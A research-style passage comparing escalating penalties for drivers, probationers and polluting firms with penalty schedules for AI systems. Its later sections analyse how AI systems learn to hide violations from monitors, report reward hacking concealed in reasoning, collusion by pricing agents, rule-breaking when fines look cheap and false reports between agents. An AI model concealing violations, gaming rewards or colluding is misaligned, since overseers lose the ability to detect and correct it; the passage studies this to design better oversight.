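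Two reforms changed how penalties for drivers escalate. In 1992 Quebec began to link insurance premiums to points, so that drivers paid for early offences as well as losing their licence after later ones. Violations fell by 15%. In 2011 Norway doubled the points for drivers in their first two years, who now lose their licence at the second offence instead of the third or fourth. TØI found that new drivers' crash risk then fell more than that of drivers in general, and considers the doubled points a possible explanation. Norway's reform is unusually close to a test of how the growth rate of penalties affects behaviour, because the government made the schedule steeper only for new drivers. But they may have improved for other reasons, such as better training.

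SWOV notes that nobody has directly studied how progressive fines affect road safety, in the Netherlands or elsewhere. A Dutch scenario analysis projects that they could cut road deaths by 5%.

### Mild first sanctions in shared resources

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for starting with light penalties. She examined communities that share fisheries, pastures, forests or irrigation water. In the communities that had lasted for generations, the first penalty was often small, and later ones rose with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone gathering too much from the common land might ask for a little cash or some sake. Villagers who persisted risked ostracism and, in the worst cases, banishment.

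Ostrom's explanation is that most people will follow a rule if they believe others are following it too. A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed and shows everyone else that the guards are doing their job. A heavy fine for a mistake, or for taking water in an emergency, could cause resentment and make the offender less willing to cooperate.

Ostrom compared the lasting communities with others that had failed or looked fragile. The cases were few and differed in many ways. Communities with mild first sanctions also tended to have clear boundaries, guards who answered to the users, and rules the users helped write. The causation could also run the other way, since a community whose members already obey the rules can safely be lenient.

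Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies relevant to Ostrom's principles and found the principles generally well supported, so it is less likely that Ostrom's choice of cases produced the pattern. The review doesn't isolate the effect of the sanctions, because most of the evidence comes from comparing whole communities. Neighbours who use the same canal every day also see most violations, so these mild penalties were usually backed by good monitoring.

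### Small penalties that come quickly

In Judge Steven Alm's court in Hawaii, penalties for breaking probation used to escalate much too late. People often missed or failed as many as ten drug tests before a report reached the court, which could then send them to prison for years. Alm replaced this with a programme called HOPE, in which a judge warns each person in open court that every violation will bring an immediate but short stay in jail. Participants call a hotline every morning to find out whether they have to take a test that day, and the court usually holds a hearing within 72 hours of a violation. HOPE made punishment quicker and more certain, but as Alm described it to participants, the penalty hardly grows with repeated violations.

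Hawken and Kleiman (2009) evaluated HOPE in a randomised trial with 493 people at high risk of violating their probation. After a year, 13% of those assigned to HOPE had failed a drug test, compared with 46% of the others. The HOPE group had also spent an average of 138 days in jail or prison, compared with 267 for the others, even though the programme was quicker to jail them.

Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues repeated the trial with more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas (*Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment*, 2016). The table compares the two trials. Follow-up lasted 12 months in Hawaii and 650 days in the other states.

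| Outcome | Hawaii, usual probation | Hawaii, HOPE | Four states, usual probation | Four states, HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 47% | 21% | 44% | 40% |
| Probation revoked | 15% | 7% | 22% | 26% |

In Hawaii, the arrest rate was 26 percentage points lower with HOPE. In the other states it was 4 points lower, which could be due to chance, and the rate of new convictions was 28% with HOPE and 26% without it.

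Poor execution doesn't obviously explain the difference. In the four states, most violations led to a hearing, usually within a week, and most penalties followed within three days of the hearing. Alm blames departures from the original design, and says HOPE always combined sanctions with treatment and rewards. Kleiman blames a design that was too rigid to fit local conditions. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* quotes the researchers' caution that the results "do not say do not implement HOPE". The researchers advise agencies to consider first what their existing probation already does.

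The Hawaiian result also weakened with time. After 76 months, 42% of the HOPE group and 47% of the comparison group had a new arrest, though only 13% of the HOPE group had returned to prison, compared with 27% of the comparison group. About a third of the comparison group had entered HOPE by then, which would shrink any difference.

O'Connell, Brent and Visher (2016) reported a Delaware trial of a programme that combined frequent drug tests with sanctions that increased in steps. Among 384 people, 53% of those in the programme had a new arrest within 18 months, compared with 56% of the others. Recorded probation violations were higher in the programme, at 30% compared with 21%. More frequent testing finds more violations, so this figure could rise even if behaviour improved. Likewise, if overseers tighten an AI system's monitoring and penalties together, its recorded violations could rise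 even if its behaviour improved.

Threats work better on people who are able to comply. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski (2008) ran a trial in New Jersey with 198 people on probation who owed money to the courts and whom officials judged able to pay. In the ordinary group, 13% paid everything they owed, compared with 39% of those who received a notice threatening jail and 34% of a third group that also got compulsory community service and help finding work. An addict who can't stop using a drug is closer to saturation, where a larger penalty has no effect on behaviour.

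Harsher penalties alone have a poor record of deterring offences that are unlikely to be detected. Finland doubled its maximum sentence for drink-driving from two years to four in 1950, and in 1957 raised it to eight for fatal accidents. Ross (1982), in *Deterring the Drinking Driver*, found no obvious drop in accidents after either change. He suggests that drivers who don't expect to be caught pay little attention to the sentence, and that police and judges are reluctant to apply penalties they consider extreme.

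### Warnings, fines and closer scrutiny for firms

Regulators often start with a warning because they want firms to fix problems without a legal fight. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) turned this practice into a theory in *Responsive Regulation*, which describes enforcement as a pyramid. Persuasion and warning letters form the base and settle most cases. Civil fines and criminal penalties come next, and at the top the regulator suspends or revokes the firm's licence. The regulator moves up a level if the firm doesn't cooperate and comes back down if it does. The threat of suspension or revocation is meant to make firms cooperate at the lower levels, so that the regulator rarely has to carry it out.

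American air-pollution rules follow a similar pattern, although without a routine loss of licence. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats most plants that break the rules as regular violators, and those with repeated or especially serious violations as high-priority violators. Each quarter, inspectors visit about 8% of compliant plants, 23% of regular violators and 40% of high-priority violators. Fines average about $40, $610 and $8,050 per quarter for the same three groups. A plant leaves high-priority status only after resolving every outstanding violation, so it can't clear its record just by waiting.

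In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) calculated how plants would behave under other penalty schedules. They estimate that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total in fines, or the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines to keep the damage constant.

Blundell and colleagues simulated how plants would respond to those alternatives, which no group of plants actually experienced. The simulation relies on estimates of how costly plants find fines, inspections and repairs, which they inferred from differences in enforcement between regions and industries, using records of 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. An earlier version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), has slightly different totals and gives results for four levels of steepness. In the second row, fines rise in proportion to pollution damage, which is about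 twice as high among high-priority violators.

| Fines for high-priority violators, compared with regular violators | Average fine per plant | Pollution damage per plant | Plants in high-priority status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $1,900 | $1.51 million | 2.7% |
| About 2 times as high | $1,540 | $1.51 million | 14.3% |
| About 13 times as high (actual) | $300 | $1.51 million | 1.3% |
| About 26 times as high | $350 | $1.47 million | 1.0% |

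Fines and damage are averages per quarter over all plants, including compliant ones. In the first two rows, the overall level of fines is set so that damage stays at its actual level. On these estimates, the existing schedule achieves that level with far lower fines than the flatter ones, and making it twice as steep would reduce damage by less than 3%.

The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of rising fines, because the flatter schedules in the first two rows remove the stigma of high-priority status as well as the steep fines. That status can damage a plant's reputation, and in the simpler of two models, plants behave as if the status itself were a fine of $10,900 per quarter, more than the average fine that comes with it.

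The results also depend heavily on how much plants' costs differ. Removing escalation while keeping total fines constant would raise damage by about 21% if all plants had the same costs, but by 167% when the model lets costs vary. Escalation helps more when costs vary because the EPA doesn't know which plants can make repairs cheaply. Those plants respond to the low early fines, so only the rest need the high ones. Developers would gain less from this sorting if they are dealing with a single AI system and can measure how large a penalty it takes to make it comply. Both models also assume that plants know how likely each penalty is.

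### Rising and falling fines in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can vary how fast a fine grows while holding everything else constant. Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues did this in the experiment on Emons's theory and found that falling fines reduced risky behaviour more than rising ones. This does not necessarily contradict the results for air pollution, because a first violation means something different in the two settings.

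In Emons's model, the first offence is a deliberate choice, but an industrial plant can also break the rules because a worker closed the wrong valve. Repairs then take time. A high-priority violator that has invested in a repair still has about a 25% chance of keeping that status at the end of the next quarter. A heavy first fine would often fall on a firm that was about to fix the problem anyway. Whether fines should rise or fall with repeat violations may therefore depend on how many first violations are deliberate.

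Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) compared frequent inspections and small fines with rare inspections and large fines in four experiments with 816 participants. The expected fine was the same in both cases, but people broke the rule less often when inspections were frequent. This could be a particular problem for rising schedules, because the upper steps will do little to prevent a first offence if people give little weight to large fines they rarely experience. Participants in such experiments stand to lose only small sums, so the results may not hold for someone who risks a career or a prison term.

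### Which human responses might carry over

Field programs almost never changed only how fast penalties grew. HOPE changed the testing, the speed of hearings and the way judges warned people, while California lengthened sentences and delayed parole in the same law. These studies can therefore show whether a whole system of enforcement reduced violations, but not how much larger each penalty should be than the last.

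The penalties people face can also differ from the written schedule. People arrested in Kern County, California, were over 13 times as likely to be sent to prison with a strike enhancement as people arrested in San Francisco County. An AI developer could apply every step automatically, so the same written schedule might be much steeper in practice for an AI agent than for people.

Prison also prevents crime by locking people up, so total crime could fall under a three-strikes law even if the threat deterred nobody. Suspending an AI agent's access would reduce its violations in the same way. To measure deterrence, developers would have to count violations only among agents that are still running and have not yet reached the severe steps.

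Findings about stigma and habit are harder to apply to AI systems. A plant's managers may fear seeing it on a public list of polluters, but an AI agent loses nothing comparable unless its record affects its goals. A system that can't yet follow a rule is roughly like a person who breaks one out of habit, though retraining the system may be much easier than treating an addiction.

The fading effect of penalty points may be more relevant. For the effect to fade, drivers only have to learn how rarely anyone checks, and an AI agent that can read its own logs might learn this within days. Steeper penalties would then have to make up for the agent knowing it was unlikely to be caught.

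## Evidence that AI systems learn to hide violations

Penalties are based on the violations that overseers detect, and detected violations can fall while the system breaks the rule as often as before. If a system can make its violations harder to detect, training favours hiding them as well as obeying the rule, because both raise the score. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

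### When hiding scores best

Suppose a system gains 10 points by breaking a rule and loses λ points each time overseers catch it. Overseers catch every open violation. The system can also hide a violation, which lowers its score by 3 points and cuts the chance of detection to 20%. Its average score is then 10 − λ for an open violation, 7 − 0.2λ for a hidden one and 0 for obeying the rule.

| λ | Open violation | Hidden violation | Compliance |
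|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | −30 | −1 | 0 |

Violating the rule openly scores best when λ is below 3.75, hiding the violation scores best between 3.75 and 35, and complying scores best above 35. If the system had no way to hide violations, complying would score best at any λ above 10.

A penalty that rises by 0.5 per update stays in the hiding range for about 62 updates, and one that grows by 1% per update stays there for about 225. A penalty that doubles with each update crosses the range in three or four updates. This is a good argument for fast growth, because it gives the system less time to learn to hide violations. The hiding may also persist once learned, since a system that hides nearly every violation by the time the penalty λ passes 35 may rarely try obeying the rule.

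If hiding is perfect, a hidden violation scores 7 at every λ, so no penalty brings compliance, but better detection can. If overseers caught half of all hidden violations, the range of λ in which hiding scores best would shrink to between 6 and 14. If they caught 70%, that range would disappear, and a λ just above 10 would again be enough to bring compliance.

A very high λ also makes overseers' mistakes more damaging. Suppose a useful answer is worth 1.5 more than a refusal, but overseers wrongly flag it 5% of the time. The refusal scores better once λ passes 30, so the system would start refusing before it stopped hiding violations.

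The example assumes that the gain, the reward lost by hiding and the chance of detection stay the same throughout training. In practice, hiding could become easier with experience, or overseers could get better at spotting it. The example also assumes that λ keeps rising at the same pace after the system starts to hide, but under the basic update it does not.

### How hiding slows the penalty down

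If the measured cost is the share of tasks in which overseers catch a violation, and the limit is 0.10, a system that openly breaks the rule in every task has a measured cost of 1, which is 0.90 above the limit. If the system hides every violation, the measured cost drops to 0.20, only 0.10 above the limit. Under the basic update, λ therefore grows nine times more slowly in the range where the system hides violations. If λ grows by 0.5 per update for open violations, it would need about 560 updates to cross that range, instead of 62 at the open-violation rate. Doubling λ whenever the measured cost is above the limit would avoid this slowdown.

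Hiding can also return after λ crosses the range. Once the system obeys the rule, the measured cost is below the limit and λ starts to fall. When λ drops below 35, hiding again brings the system more reward than obeying. λ would then hover around 35, with the system hiding a violation in about half of its tasks. Overseers would catch a fifth of those and measure a cost of 0.10, exactly at the limit, although the true violation rate would be five times as high.

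With a limit of 0.25, λ would never cross the range, because the measured violation rate would already be within the limit if the system hid every violation. λ would hover around 3.75 while the system broke the rule in every task. Proportional and derivative terms would not fix this, since they use the same measurement. Developers who knew the detection rate could correct for it by setting a stricter limit, but to estimate that rate they would have to investigate a random sample of tasks much more thoroughly than usual.

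### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and produced no released model.

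During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who counted only those words would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

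In a comparable run where training no longer used the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since a model may find more of them as training goes on, even without a penalty.

Leaving something out of the reasoning probably lowers a model's score very little. If hiding lowered the score by 0.1 instead of 3 in the example above, it would score best from λ = 0.125 upwards, so even a mild penalty could be enough to encourage it. However, Google did not vary the growth rate of the penalty, so the incident can't show whether faster growth would have led to more hiding or less.

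Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Reasoning can be a poor guide to behaviour in other cases too. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on a faulty reward exploited it in at least 59% of coding answers, and monitors that read the models' reasoning often missed the exploitation.

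### Harmful answers that a cost model misjudges

A violation can also go undetected because the cost model, a network trained on people's judgements to score harm, makes a mistake. As λ rises, training pushes the AI system harder to find answers with low cost scores, including harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as nearly harmless. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, where the learned score keeps improving but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

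In the first section's example, the harmful answer had a reward of 4 and a harm score of 1, and the refusal had a reward of 1.5 and a harm score of 0. If we add a second harmful answer with a reward of 3.5, which the cost model mistakenly scores at 0.2, it scores best of the three when λ is between 0.625 and 10. The useful medical answer, with a reward of 3, also had a harm score of 0.2. No value of λ can remove the misjudged answer and keep the medical one, because both have the same harm score and the misjudged answer has a higher reward.

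The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, affects how much this matters. Suppose the starting model gives the plainly harmful answer half the time, gives the misjudged one once in 1,000 times, and otherwise refuses. With λ = 5 and a KL weight of 0.1, the ideal model from the earlier formula would give the misjudged answer about 98% of the time. The cost model's average harm score would be about 0.2, even though nearly every answer was harmful. With a KL weight of 1, the ideal model would give the misjudged answer only about 0.5% of the time, but it would still give the plainly harmful answer almost 8% of the time.

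Training a new cost model in each round, as Dai and colleagues did, lets people mark violations that the previous one missed, which is a reason to hold λ steady until they have done so. The hiding example favours fast growth because it assumes a fixed chance of detection. If developers can improve detection during training, it may be better to raise λ slowly at first and faster once detection is more reliable. The Safe RLHF experiments can't test this because too much else changed between rounds.

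*Certifiable Safe RLHF* raises a different concern, that the training method for these cost models makes them over-penalise safe answers. In its example, a cost model correctly scores a harmful answer (2.61) above a safe one (−0.92), but the calculated training error is about 12. The calculation appears to swap the two answers. The ranking formula gives a low error when the first answer has the higher cost, and the example puts the safe answer first. With the harmful answer first, the ranking error would be about 0.03, so the example is poor evidence of a systematic fault.

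### Agents told of sanctions in simulated markets

A deployed agent that has information about its penalties can respond to them without further training. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, decided how much of two products to make. Left alone, the firms often divided the market by specialising in one product each, although nobody had told them to collude.

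In one version of the experiment, a program monitored the market and told both firms their status every round. A first violation led to a warning. Later ones led to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a firm's profit for the round, followed by temporary suspension. Firms could regain good standing after several rounds of better behaviour. The notices listed the kinds of behaviour under review and warned that penalties could increase, but the published samples do not give the size of the next fine.

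Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and 5.6% of the 90 runs with sanctions. A written ban without sanctions had little effect, and severe collusion still occurred in 44.4% of runs. The sanctions reduced average collusion for all three models tested and for all three pairings of different models. Over the 90 runs with sanctions, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions.

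As in Becker's framework, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wanted the expected sanction to be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. The hiding example follows the same rule. At λ = 35, a 20% chance of detection produces an expected penalty of 7, which equals the gain the system has left after subtracting what it gives up to hide the violation.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from honest competition. The researchers measured collusion by the same two quantities that the program monitored, which were how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. If the firms had found another way to keep prices high, such as both limiting their output equally, this measure could have missed it. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that competition increased, but fines explain some of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge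 that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. They tried several versions of the rules before the main experiment but compared only the chosen one with the alternatives, so the results don't show whether a steeper schedule would work better.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with a penalty that the agents were not told about. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The penalty grew with a running total of past overcharging, which lost 10% of its value each round. The agents saw only their profit after the penalty. In the table, a collusion index of 0 means competitive prices and 1 means monopoly prices.

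| Condition | Collusion index | Runs with prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning only | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty only | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |

These results are for agents told to avoid anything that would undermine profits. When the instructions mentioned the benefits of undercutting a competitor, average prices were slightly below the competitive level even without a regulator. Garra searched the agents' written plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that the agents had worked out what was reducing their profits. The penalty therefore seems to have worked through its effect on results, as a training weight does, even though the model's parameters did not change. Seven runs per condition are too few to say how much better the penalty is than a warning, and Garra tested only one set of penalty settings.

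Simpler pricing agents that learn by trial and error also respond to the size of a penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which their collusion fell towards zero as the penalty increased. In all these markets, the regulator had accurate records of every price or quantity. A simulation in which agents could falsify or omit records would better test whether sanctions lead to hiding.

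### A small fine that reduced compliance

Escalating penalties usually start with a small fine, which for some models may be worse than no fine. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions included an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

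With no fine mentioned, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount the company would save by breaking the rule. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. It fell less for five other models, and the remaining five still complied every time.

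Okamoto and colleagues compare this result to a study of daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. A model may also treat a fine as a price when its instructions contain both a fine and a reminder to save money. The fines in this experiment did not rise with repeated offences, so it is unclear whether warning of a much larger next fine would have prevented the effect.

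The agents rarely hid what they were doing. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and broke it anyway. The share of violations in which the model didn't mention the regulation ranged from 1.6% to 7.4%, depending on the model, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four most compliant overall. But these agents had little reason to hide anything, since admitting a violation did not make a fine more likely, whereas in Google's training run, mentioning a shortcut lowered the model's score.

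### Sanctions that agents impose on one another

Developers could also let agents police each other, but results from shared-resource games are mixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The agents as a whole did best if everyone contributed, but each agent did best by keeping its tokens and benefiting from the others' contributions. Agents could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that traditional language models contributed 69% to 94% in this game. Models trained to reason at length contributed only 27% to 63%, and explicitly reasoned in favour of letting others contribute.

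In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding punishment to a similar game slightly lowered contributions at every model size tested. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, which may be why punishment did not help. The size of the punishment can also matter. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents that refused to cooperate took over when the models chose the size of punishments. In one experiment, other strategies displaced them when the researchers fixed the punishment ratio at 6 to 1.

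Agents can also corrupt the measurement of violations by making false accusations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors, either prompted to behave aggressively or trained on unrelated bad data, such as harmful medical advice. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version one report was enough to remove the accused agent.

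In the marketing and chatbot simulations, bad agents trained on the unrelated data filed false reports against honest competitors, and good agents were removed from the market almost as quickly as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its whole record, with penalties that grew for repeated false reports. Their best design removed half as many good agents as the simplest one while removing the same share of bad ones. Part of that gain came from judging agents on their record instead of on single reports. No design was best in every simulation.
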